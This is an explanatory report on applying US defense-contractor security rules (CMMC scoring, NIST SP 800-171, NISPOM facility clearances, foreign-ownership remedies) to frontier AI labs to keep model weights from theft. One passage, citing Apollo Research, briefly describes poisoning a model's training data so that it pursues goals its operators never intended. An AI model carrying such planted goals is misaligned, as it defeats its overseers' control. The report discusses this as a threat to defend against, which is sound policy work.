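# Defense contractor security rules as a model for protecting frontier AI labs

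## What defense contractors guard and what AI labs guard

US companies that work for the Department of Defense keep large amounts of government information on their own premises and computers, and federal rules govern how they protect it. The rules set cybersecurity requirements for unclassified information, and they require clearances for companies that handle classified material and government background checks on the people who work with it. In the past few years, people have begun to debate whether some or all of these rules should also apply to frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The concern is that a foreign state will break into one of these labs, or recruit someone inside it, and steal a copy of its best model.

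### Model weights

A trained AI model consists of a great many numbers, called weights. At the start of training, they are more or less random. The lab then runs vast quantities of text and other data through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to slightly improve the model's predictions. The model's abilities depend on the final values of the weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

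RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts on how labs might protect their weights. It focused on this one secret because the weights embody nearly everything expensive about making a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements to the training method. A rival would have to pay for all of that again to reproduce the weights independently. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which the labs have long since surpassed with newer models. Running a model costs far less. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words (three words make about four tokens). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 11 trillion words.

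To use stolen weights, a thief also needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many engineers need and any of them could memorize. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

Someone who steals the design of a jet engine still needs the alloys, machine tools and experienced engineers to build it, while stolen model weights are a finished product that can run as soon as they are on suitable computers. A lab that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy on someone else's servers, and it has no way to get that copy back.

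Model weights are easier to protect than classified documents in one way and harder in another. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes a copy leaving a network easier to notice than an employee photographing a forty-page report. But a classified report can stay in a safe most of the time, while a commercial model has to be loaded on machines that answer customers around the clock. RAND acknowledged that this limits how far a lab can isolate the model.

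A state might steal the weights to save the cost of training and let its own companies catch up with a competitor immediately. It could also use the model, unmonitored, for tasks that the developer tries to prevent, such as cyber operations. Labs replace their models often, so a stolen copy soon becomes outdated, but if it was dangerous when new, it is still dangerous. US policy already addresses theft of this general kind. Lawfare quoted President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 as seeking, among other things, to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries".

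Little is publicly known about how often states attempt this. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Those leaks became public knowledge, but an intelligence service would have every reason to keep its copy secret, so a short list of known leaks is weak evidence either way. The concern applies only to models that developers keep closed. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, after which guarding any one copy is pointless.

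### Three classes of defense information

The rules a defense contractor must follow depend on the class of information it holds. The least sensitive class is federal contract information. The official definition, on the Department of War's *About CMMC* page (the Defense Department has also used that name since September 2025), covers information not intended for public release that the government provides to a firm, or the firm generates for the government, under a contract to develop or deliver a product or service. It excludes information the government has already published and simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment. A delivery schedule would normally count as federal contract information.

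Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is more sensitive but still not classified. It is information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. The category extends well beyond defense and includes personal records and law enforcement investigations. In a defense firm, it is often technical data, such as the drawings for an aircraft part.

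Classified information is the best-known class. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official may classify information only if they judge that its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they can identify or describe that damage. The information is Confidential if disclosure could be expected to cause "damage", Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information unclassified. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear secrets.

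All three definitions require some tie to the government, and it is far from obvious that weights a company trained with its own money have one.

Each class has its own rules and its own way of checking them. A clause in the general federal purchasing rules sets 15 basic requirements for protecting federal contract information. CUI is covered by NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that has 110 requirements in the revision the Defense Department uses. A clause in the department's own contracting regulations, known as DFARS, makes that standard binding. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the department's program for checking whether firms meet both sets of requirements as their contracts oblige them to. A firm must reach a stated CMMC level before it can win a contract that calls for one.

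The rules on who checks contractors' protection of CUI changed in the summer of 2026. The department had planned to require contractors handling CUI to pass an outside certification assessment by an authorized private firm, starting November 10. On July 13 it suspended that plan. As the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) explained, contractors must still protect the information, but the department now enforces this duty through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments. Officials also told contracting officers to remove the outside certification requirement from contracts that already contained it.

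Contractors that assess their own security risk legal liability if they overstate it to win a contract. A law-firm note on JD Supra warned contractors, ahead of an earlier deadline, that failing to meet the NIST standard could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who bill it on false pretenses.

The rules for classified information are stricter. A firm needs a facility clearance, a government finding that the company as a whole may access classified information, and the employees who handle the material need personnel clearances. The conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Assessors from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) check whether cleared firms comply, according to *NISPOM in 2026* (Jones, 2026), a guide on a recruitment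 site for cleared workers. The penalties are in a section of the same rule, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*.

| Class of information | Rules that protect it | Who checks | What a firm loses if it fails | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements; CMMC Level 1 | The firm itself, every year | Awards that call for Level 1 | Department of War |
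| CUI | NIST SP 800-171, through DFARS; CMMC Level 2 | The firm itself, every three years, with a yearly affirmation; government assessors in selected cases | Awards that call for Level 2; possibly money, under the False Claims Act | Department of War; JD Supra |
| Classified information | NISPOM, with facility and personnel clearances | DCSA, for firms under the Defense Department's oversight | New classified contracts if the government invalidates the clearance; all classified material if it revokes the clearance | Jones; Code of Federal Regulations |

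Invalidation works as a suspension. The firm may continue its existing classified work if the agency that awarded the contract agrees, but it cannot bid for or receive new classified work. Revocation is for firms that cannot or will not protect classified information, and it requires them to return or dispose of all the classified material they hold.

Nearly every loss in the table is a loss of government business. That is a serious threat to a missile-parts maker whose only customer is the government, but less serious for a lab that earns most of its money from consumers and private firms.

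### Where the rules came from

The regimes grew up separately, over about thirty years.

- January 6, 1993: President George H. W. Bush founded the National Industrial Security Program through *Executive Order 12829* (Federal Register, 1993). Its principle was that classified information in a contractor's hands should have protection equivalent to what it gets inside the government. The order made the Secretary of Defense responsible for inspecting contractors and deciding on their eligibility and their employees', though the intelligence and nuclear agencies kept authority over their own secrets.
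- November 4, 2010: President Obama created the CUI category through *Executive Order 13556* (Federal Register, 2010). Until then each agency had its own markings and handling rules for sensitive unclassified material, a system the order called an "inefficient, confusing patchwork".
- December 30, 2015: the Defense Department gave its contractors until December 31, 2017 to implement SP 800-171. It had introduced the duty that August, and companies had objected that they needed more time. In the notice of the change, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2015), officials estimated that the rule might apply to 10,000 contractors. By submitting an offer, a firm represented that it would meet the deadline.
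- 2019: the department announced CMMC, on the dating in SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) counts from 2020 instead. Contracts began to include it only on November 10, 2025.

The operating manual for classified work became a federal regulation in February 2021, and contractors had six months to implement it.

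### What labs might borrow

The question is which parts of these regimes, if any, the United States should copy for frontier labs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compared seven US compliance regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that the regimes rested on four elements: an organization with the authority and expertise to run the regime, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to punish failure. Where one of the four was weak, firms complied less and left more gaps in their security. A government could therefore borrow the inspectors from one defense regime without its list of controls, or the background checks without the contracts, but it would have to supply the missing elements from somewhere else.

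Mitch and colleagues also explain why the choice is hard. Some labs have made voluntary security commitments, but they are racing one another, and security takes time and money. Strict requirements could slow innovation, shut out small firms and weaken the US position against foreign competitors. How much of these drawbacks to accept depends a good deal on how dangerous one expects the models to become, and people who disagree about the rules often already disagree about the danger.

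Five answers are in play:

- Labs could come under the contractor cybersecurity rules, so that they would have to implement SP 800-171 and demonstrate it through CMMC.
- The government could treat labs, or the parts of them that hold the weights, as cleared facilities under the NISPOM, with federal inspectors and limits on foreign ownership.
- It could vet the lab employees who are able to reach the weights, as it vets people who handle classified information.
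- It could adopt a standard written for model weights, such as one based on RAND's five security levels, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes alongside a range of attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.
- Or it could leave security to the labs and offer them help, including threat intelligence, access to government penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) and access to its vetting programs, an approach that Mitch and colleagues rated lowest both for the burden on industry and for the security it would achieve.

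## The case for putting labs under the contractor cybersecurity rules

One reason to put labs under the contractor cybersecurity rules is that the rules already exist. The Defense Department has a list of requirements, a procedure for checking them, a score that determines which firms pass, and contract clauses that bind the firms. The government could adapt all of this to secure model weights instead of starting from scratch. Congress took this approach in December 2025, when it told the department to build its security rules for AI on CMMC as far as possible. Earlier that year, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had proposed CMMC's highest level as one condition for federal help with large AI data centers (IFP, 2025). How much either idea would change at a lab depends on the rules' specific requirements.

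### The 110 requirements

The Defense Department still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (2020), last updated in January 2021. Its 110 requirements fall into 14 families. Six cover computers and networks: access control, identification and authentication, audit records, configuration management, communications protection and system integrity. Four cover people, buildings and objects: training, personnel security, physical protection and storage media handling. The other four are incident response, maintenance, risk assessment and security assessment.

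NIST has broken the requirements into assessment objectives, smaller statements that an assessor can check one at a time. ComplianceForge's *NIST 800-171*, a page from a company that sells compliance documents, puts their number at 320, or about three per requirement. Under the program's governing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a firm meets a requirement only if it satisfies every applicable objective and shows this with finished evidence, which excludes drafts and unapproved policies.

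The number of computers these requirements cover depends on where the protected information goes. The CMMC rule applies to every machine that processes, stores or transmits CUI, and to the machines that provide security for them. A parts maker can keep its drawings on a few servers and leave the rest of the business outside the rule's scope. A lab would find that much harder if the government treated model weights as CUI, assuming the law allowed it. The rule defines processing to include accessing, editing and generating information. Training edits the weights at every step, and answering a customer's query requires reading them, so the rule would cover the training cluster, the storage and the machines that serve customers.

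A lab could keep its researchers' laptops outside the rule's scope by having the researchers do all work on the weights through remote desktops. Under the rule, a computer is out of scope if it only displays a remote desktop and exchanges nothing with it beyond keyboard, mouse and screen signals.

Inside the boundary, a lab would probably notice five of the requirements most:

- Every user needs multi-factor login, which means a second proof of identity besides a password. Firms typically introduce it first for administrators and people working remotely, and a firm that stops there has not met the requirement.
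- Encryption that protects CUI has to come from a product validated under a federal standard known as FIPS. Good encryption without the validation counts as a gap. A lab would have to find validated products that can keep up with a training cluster, or persuade the department's chief information officer that some other measure is equally effective, which the rule allows.
- The firm has to control its connections to outside systems. Labs may have many of these, including cloud providers, data suppliers and outside testers.
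- Systems open to the public have to be separate from internal ones. The rule gives a firm with no public systems in scope as an example of when this doesn't apply, but a lab that sells a chatbot has public systems at the center of its business.
- The firm needs an up-to-date system security plan that describes each system in scope, how it meets the requirements, and what it connects to. A lab that rebuilt its training cluster would have to rewrite the plan.

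NIST itself replaced Revision 2 with Revision 3 in May 2024 (Ross and Pillitteri, *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*). The new version has 97 requirements and three additional families (planning, the acquisition of systems and services, and supply chain risk), according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Final Version of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*. It has fewer requirements than Revision 2 but isn't a lighter standard. GovWin's *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* counted 19 new requirements and 49 new "organization-defined parameters", which are blanks for specific values.

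Revision 2 often tells a firm to do something "periodically", and under CMMC the firm chooses the interval, up to a year. Revision 3 drops the word, and the federal agency fills in many of the values that firms used to set. Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained* reports that the Defense Department published its values on April 15, 2025. An agency could presumably set stricter values for AI labs without changing the standard, but this is hypothetical for now because the department's contracts still refer to Revision 2.

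### Incident reports and cloud providers

DFARS clause 252.204-7012, which binds contractors to SP 800-171, also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Defense Department had also planned to make firms notify the contracting officer of any "lapses in information security", but several companies replied that nobody could tell what counted as a lapse. In its contracting rule of September 2025, the department dropped the idea and said that the 72-hour reports already gave sufficient notice of incidents. According to the Department of War, the clause remains in force despite the suspension of CMMC's outside certifications.

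Requiring labs to report break-ins promptly might be the part of the contractor rules with the most immediate value for AI, because the government can't help a lab contain a break-in it doesn't know about. Labs can only report the break-ins they detect, though, and a skilled intelligence service will try to avoid detection.

The clause also lets a contractor put CUI on a cloud provider's machines only if the service meets the "Moderate" baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for government use, or an equivalent. Any lab that trains or serves its models on rented machines would therefore need a provider with the right authorization for the particular service it uses, and the two companies would have to document which of them was responsible for each requirement. The lab's own assessment would cover outside firms that handle CUI but don't sell cloud services,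 such as a company that manages the lab's network.

### The three levels and the attackers in view

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), which set up the program, explained that the department had previously relied on contractors' own statements that they met SP 800-171. CMMC Level 1 covers only the 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all of SP 800-171 and has two versions, one with a self-assessment and one with a third-party assessment.

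Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, a supplement to SP 800-171. The Defense Department picked them to defend the most sensitive CUI against "advanced persistent threats", according to *NIST 800-172 and CMMC Level 3*, a support page from the compliance software company FutureFeed. The CMMC rule defines such a threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that attacks by several routes, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones. It pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. That fairly describes a foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights, so one of the better arguments for supporters is that the government has already written requirements with that kind of attacker in mind.

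A Level 3 firm must run a security operations center around the clock, though some of the staff may be remote or on call. It also needs an incident response team that can deploy within 24 hours. It must search its networks for intruders who have evaded its defenses, and conduct penetration tests at least once a year. It must limit access to its systems to equipment that it owns or has issued, isolate systems from one another physically or logically, verify that essential software is genuine, and plan for supply chain risks. If it learns something adverse about a person with access to CUI, it must make sure its systems are protected.

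Seven of the 24 requirements concern risk assessment, more than any other family. They require a firm to use intelligence about current threats when designing its systems, record why it chose each security solution, and reassess at least once a year whether those solutions work. This could be an advantage for a lab, whose systems don't much resemble an aircraft manufacturer's, because the requirements make it consider its own attackers without prescribing a particular product.

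DIBCAC, the department's own team of assessors, carries out Level 3 assessments. A firm can't apply until a third-party assessor has given it a perfect Level 2 score, and it must renew both certifications every three years. Program managers choose the level for each contract, and the department meant to reserve Level 3, in general, for "its most critical programs and technologies". A subcontractor that handles CUI for a Level 3 firm may need only Level 2. For a lab, this could be the company that cleans its training data.

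Since July 2026, the department has been able to require only Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments under CMMC. Proposing Level 3 for labs now means proposing requirements that the department has written but has stopped rolling out to its own contractors.

### How the scoring works

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a firm that undergoes a Level 2 assessment starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it hasn't met. It loses five points for a gap that could lead to significant exploitation of its network or the removal of CUI, three for a gap with a "specific and confined" effect, and one for a gap whose effect is limited or indirect. The rule assigns five points to 42 requirements, three to 14 and one to 51. The deduction for multi-factor login or encryption is three or five points, depending on how much of it the firm has in place. The system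 security plan has no point value because the assessment can't be completed without one. A firm that had a plan but met no other requirement would score −203.

A firm with a perfect score of 110 receives final status. A firm that scores at least 88 may still get conditional status, which is enough to win a contract, if the rule allows it to defer every gap. It then has 180 days to close the gaps and confirm this in a second assessment. Otherwise the conditional status expires, and the firm can't win further contracts at that level until it earns a new status.

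The list of gaps that a firm may defer is fairly short. It consists of the one-point requirements, except for five of them, plus the case in which a firm encrypts its data with an unvalidated product. Security Boulevard's *Most Teams Learn This at Assessment* (2026) counts 47 requirements that a firm can defer and 63 that it cannot. The rule produces results like these:

| Gaps at the time of assessment | Score | Result |
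|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | Final status |
| 22 one-point gaps, all deferrable | 88 | Conditional status for 180 days |
| 23 one-point gaps, all deferrable | 87 | No status |
| Unvalidated encryption and 19 deferrable one-point gaps | 88 | Conditional status for 180 days |
| Multi-factor login only for remote and privileged users | 107 | No status |
| Public systems not separate from internal ones | 105 | No status |
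| No log of who enters the building | 109 | No status |

A firm can fail with 109 points, while another passes for half a year with 88, because there are five one-point requirements that a firm can't defer. They cover outside connections, information on public systems, visitor escorts, entry logs and physical access devices. All five also belong to Level 1, where the rule permits no deferrals. A firm that lacked one of them would fall short of what the department expects from a company that holds nothing more sensitive than a delivery schedule.

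The score can also overstate a firm's security. If a system such as test equipment, or a device that has to replicate an older system in the field, can't feasibly meet a requirement, the firm may describe it in its security plan as an "enduring exception", and the assessor marks the requirement as met. The assessor also marks a requirement as met if the firm has a temporary deficiency with a fix under way. The rule's example is a patch that makes an encryption product more secure but leaves it without federal validation. A sensible rule needs some allowance of this kind, and labs would probably use it heavily because they change their software so often. But it means that a firm with 110 points has either met each requirement or accounted for not meeting it.

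Scoring is simpler at Level 3. Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point, and conditional status again requires 80 percent, which means 20 points. A firm cannot defer seven specific requirements, including the security operations center, the incident response team and the supply chain plan.

Supporters of extending the rules like the scoring system because it lets a regulator say exactly what a lab has and hasn't done. Labs' own security commitments rarely use a common scale. Others worry that scoring will lead firms to pursue points instead of keeping intruders out. How contractors have scored, and whether those with good scores have kept attackers out, are empirical questions.

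### What Congress ordered for AI

Congress took a step toward applying the rules to AI in its annual defense policy bill, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework also covers the components of those systems, including source code, weights, details of methods and algorithms, the data used to develop them, and the software used to evaluate them.

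The section lists several threats, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data (material planted to make the trained model misbehave) in the supply chain, tampering by adversaries, and the exposure or theft of systems or data. It mentions insiders only in connection with the department's own workforce. The framework must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology being stolen or tampered with, and must give priority to the most capable systems, which interest attackers most.

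For contractors that hold those systems, the strictest tier must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, a legal category that includes the government's systems for intelligence, military command and classified information. This is a demanding target because CMMC was written for unclassified information. Congress wanted to start from the contractor rules but evidently didn't think the existing ones were enough for the most capable models.

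The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on NIST's 800 series of publications, which includes SP 800-171, and extend the department's existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC. To bind contractors, the secretary must amend DFARS "or take other similar action". *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as a direction to write the framework into both DFARS and CMMC. That is the most natural reading, but the wording would let the department use something other than CMMC if CMMC turned out to be unsuitable.

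Supporters of wider rules can point to the section's possible influence on companies that never sign a defense contract. Crowell & Moring thought the scale of the department's purchasing could help make its requirements a de facto standard for the whole market. Some spillover is also likely, at least within a lab, because if the department buys the same model as everyone else, its weights are the same ones the lab uses for other customers. The lab would have to protect every copy, since stealing any one of them would give a thief the model.

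Section 1513 applies only to firms whose agreements with the department involve developing, deploying, storing or hosting such systems, so a lab that does no defense work has no duties under it. But it lacks CMMC's exemption for awards made solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items. A lab could try to argue that a standard subscription qualifies for that exemption under CMMC, but the argument would be harder to make under Section 1513.

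Congress also required the secretary to consider the costs and benefits of any requirements before imposing them, and in particular to weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the reduction in risk. The rules must, as far as practicable, be narrowly tailored to the technology and tasks involved, so a company that only hosts a model might face different requirements from the one that trained it. A secretary who considered speed more important than reducing risk could do rather little and still comply with these terms.

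The section sets no date for finishing the framework or for amending DFARS. The framework must include its own timelines, budget needs and measures of progress, and the secretary had to give Congress a status update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Four weeks after that deadline, the department suspended CMMC's outside certifications and began to review the program. The framework is meant to extend that program, whose future form is now uncertain.

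Before enactment, commentators differed over what the danger was. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, welcomed Section 1513 and Section 1512, which orders a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. It was less concerned with theft than with sabotage. An outsider or insider might poison a model's training data so that the model pursued goals its commanders never intended, and standards against tampering could help the department prepare for this.

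Toh (2025), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, was more critical in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. He pointed out that the section does not address privacy. Companies train models on personal data, and an adversary who gained access to a model could reconstruct some of that data. So could the intelligence and defense agencies that use the model. He also saw a contradiction in the act as a whole, which tries to reduce the risks of AI while pushing agencies to depend more, and sooner, on the companies that supply it. On privacy, better protection of the weights would keep out the adversary but would not limit the agencies' own access.

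### The Institute for Progress's bargain

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked for ideas for a national AI plan. IFP replied that AI developers and computing firms were investing too little to keep out foreign states, and called this a market failure. A company that spent enough to resist China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind competitors that spent less, even if all of them took the danger seriously.

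If a rule works through defense contracts, only the labs that sell to the Defense Department have to pay for strict security. Those labs bear the disadvantage that IFP describes, and some may decide that the contracts aren't worth it. IFP proposed offering companies something they want more than defense contracts. The government would designate "Special Compute Zones", where it would speed up environmental permits and help finance power plants for clusters of AI computers that draw at least five gigawatts. In return, the companies would make security commitments. For the most advanced infrastructure, the government would adapt a group of existing standards and make them binding: CMMC Level 3, SP 800-171, the "High" baseline of FedRAMP, and FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for encryption products.

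The bargain would put pressure even on labs that earn little from defense contracts, because every lab building at this scale has to worry about access to electricity and land. But it would reach only labs that accept the help, and a company that found its own power or built abroad could decline. The government's leverage would also be greatest before construction and weaker once a site was running, unless the government kept providing some benefit that it could withdraw.

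It is also unclear who would have to comply, because the owner of a data center may not be the lab that trains models in it. CMMC Level 3 could require the owner to isolate systems, monitor the network and test its defenses, but the lab's employees would still access the weights from their own offices. IFP spoke of assisting the "builders, operators, and users" of the data centers, which suggests that it meant to include both owners and labs. A workable rule would need to assign each requirement to one or the other, much as the CMMC rule does for contractors and their cloud providers.

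IFP acknowledged that the standards "do not provide a complete and well-targeted set of security measures" against the most sophisticated attackers. This is a considerable concession, since those attackers were the reason for the proposal. IFP therefore proposed treating the standards as a minimum and adding direct government help with security design, staff screening, monitoring, supply chains and penetration testing, as well as research into more secure hardware.

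IFP also explained why existing high-security models don't transfer easily. The government's classified data centers prioritize confidentiality and controlled access, and they don't need great speed or size. A training cluster needs enormous numbers of chips, fast connections among them and heavy cooling, and its designers optimize for performance. IFP said that as of 2025 no AI training data center had reached SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels, at which a site could withstand routine attacks by the most capable states. It thought an SL4 data center could probably be built within a few years. It wanted the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot cluster at that level, where engineers could work out the practices missing from existing standards.

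## The case for running labs as cleared facilities

The standards in IFP's bargain are mostly meant for unclassified information, and even IFP doubted they would keep out the most capable states. The NISPOM, which governs classified information, is stricter and covers a company's owners, executives, buildings and staff as well as its computers.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this kind of security at AI labs in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the secrets of advanced AI deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, and thought the labs' security was "probably worse than a random defense contractor making bolts". The following April, the founders of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They came to similar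 conclusions after interviewing over 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers.

### How a company gets a clearance

A company can't apply for its own clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it needs a sponsor, either a government agency with classified work to award or a cleared company that wants a subcontractor. The sponsor must show that the work requires access to classified information. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for contractors, lists the five top reasons for rejecting a request, and two of them amount to failing to show this. A lab that wanted the government's protection for its weights would therefore need an agency to give it classified work. Even then, the clearance would cover the weights only if the government could classify them, which is a separate legal question.

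A cleared company must be organized under US law and located in the United States or its territories. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could take part only through an American entity. When a subsidiary seeks a clearance, the government decides whether its parent needs one too. If so, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

The company then completes two main forms, and DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) includes samples of both. The company discloses any foreign ownership and other foreign ties on Standard Form 328, and signs DD Form 441, the security agreement, to accept its duties under the NISPOM.

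The company must also have three officials who hold personnel clearances at the same level as the facility's. With rare exceptions, they must be US citizens.

- The senior management official, usually the chief executive or someone of similar rank, has to keep up with the facility's classified operations and make decisions in light of classified reports on threats. This person can't delegate accountability for the facility to a subordinate.
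- The facility security officer directs the security measures.
- The insider threat program senior official runs the program that looks for employees who might betray the company. The facility security officer may hold this post as well.

The government can require clearances for other people with power over the company, such as a majority shareholder or an influential director. Or it can let the board formally exclude them from classified information, in which case the board must affirm that they hold no position from which they could harm the company's classified work. A founder would find it hard to run a lab under these rules without undergoing a government background check.

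The insider threat program must bring together information from across the company that might point to a spy or saboteur. Before they get access, and every year after that, cleared employees receive training on how foreign services recruit insiders. DCSA's *ISL 2026-01* (2026), a letter to contractors dated May 20, sets out the minimum standards for these programs in one place and states that DCSA will assess compliance.

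A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval to store classified material, and a government official has to authorize any computer system that will process it. The company must monitor what users do on the system. Changes that affect security may require a new authorization, which could be awkward for a lab that is always altering its training clusters.

DCSA reviews cleared companies at intervals that depend on risk. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and its staff may examine any area or container under the company's control. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior management official certifies in writing that it has done so and has taken corrective action. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI. The company must also tell DCSA about suspicious approaches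 to cleared employees and anything that casts doubt on those employees.

### How long it takes, and how many companies have one

There is no official average for how long it takes to get a facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes DCSA as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". The same site's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* gives the agency's targets for the early steps. The company should submit its documents between days 10 and 20, and its managers' applications and fingerprints by day 45.

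The managers' clearances or significant foreign ownership can then delay the process, according to a DCSA briefing (2023). ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported that a Secret clearance for industry takes 156 days, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. As a rough estimate, a company whose managers apply on day 45 and wait that long would be cleared after about six and a half months, if its ownership causes no delay. A Top Secret facility would probably take longer. DCSA can issue an interim clearance sooner, at its discretion.

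DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts, according to k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that DCSA conducted over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal 2025, with over 470 staff and a budget of just over $160 million for this work. On average, that is one review per facility every two to three years and about 27 facilities per staff member. A handful of labs would add little to the total, but a company that releases a new model every few months would need much closer attention than the average facility gets.

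### What foreign investors would mean for a lab

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can't get a clearance until the government is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if the foreign interest has never used that power.

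The Code of Federal Regulations provides five main remedies for foreign ownership, which run roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What happens to the foreign investor | Effect on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has no right to a board seat | It keeps its shares, and the board certifies every year that it can't reach classified information | None |
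| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | It keeps the seat, and at least one cleared US citizen serves as an outside director | None |
| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | It keeps a voice on the board but can't have a majority | Access to Top Secret and certain other material generally requires a finding that this is consistent with national security |
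| Proxy agreement | As above | It gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens approved by the government | None |
| Voting trust | As above | It transfers legal title to its shares to such people | None |

A controlling foreign owner has to choose between keeping its influence over the company and letting the company have full access to classified information. According to the US Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, a special security agreement restricts what classified information the company may see. A proxy agreement or voting trust removes that restriction, but leaves the owner with little more than the profits and, if the agreement allows, a say over events such as a merger or asset sale.

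Suppose a sovereign wealth fund from a Gulf state buys 10 percent of a lab's voting shares. If the fund can't appoint a director, a board resolution might be enough. *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, published by DCSA's predecessor, DSS, gives a nearly identical example with a British investor. If the fund gets a board seat, the lab will probably need a security control agreement. A veto over board decisions could call for something stronger even if the stake is small, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It also reports that a minority stake may need a remedy starting at 5 percent.

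The government might treat the sovereign wealth fund, which a state owns, less leniently than the British investor. It also considers whether a foreign state owns any part of the investor, any record of espionage against US targets, and what security agreements the United States has with the country.

Under a security control agreement, the lab would have to set up a permanent board committee of cleared directors. The committee would meet DCSA at least once a year and send it a compliance report. The lab would need a plan for keeping its networks separate from the fund's, and generally couldn't share an address with the fund. It would also need a technology control plan to keep non-citizens away from information they aren't authorized to see, using measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. That plan covers the lab's own employees, and might disrupt them more than it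 would the fund.

Foreign influence can come from loans or sales as well as shares. If a Gulf state lent the lab money or became one of its largest customers, DCSA could ask the lab to change the contracts, find other sources of income or separate the unit that does classified work. A data center in the Gulf would be ineligible for a facility clearance because of its location.

These rules would still allow foreign investment, but they would complicate fundraising for labs. A cleared lab would have to report material changes in its foreign ties and tell the government when it entered talks that might reasonably lead to foreign control. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, warns that negotiating a remedy lengthens the clearance process. A lab that already had a clearance could usually keep it while negotiating in good faith, but could lose it if it refused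 a remedy.

### Closed rooms

Some intelligence is so sensitive that people may work on it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes these facilities as having thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers with no connection to outside networks. Staff must leave phones, USB drives and fitness trackers outside certain areas, and few people may enter more than one working area.

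Aschenbrenner wanted all AI researchers to work in SCIFs. He also wanted the data centers used to train and run models to be cut off from outside networks and protected like the most secure military bases. AI Frontiers said a national AI project would probably need more security than most SCIFs have.

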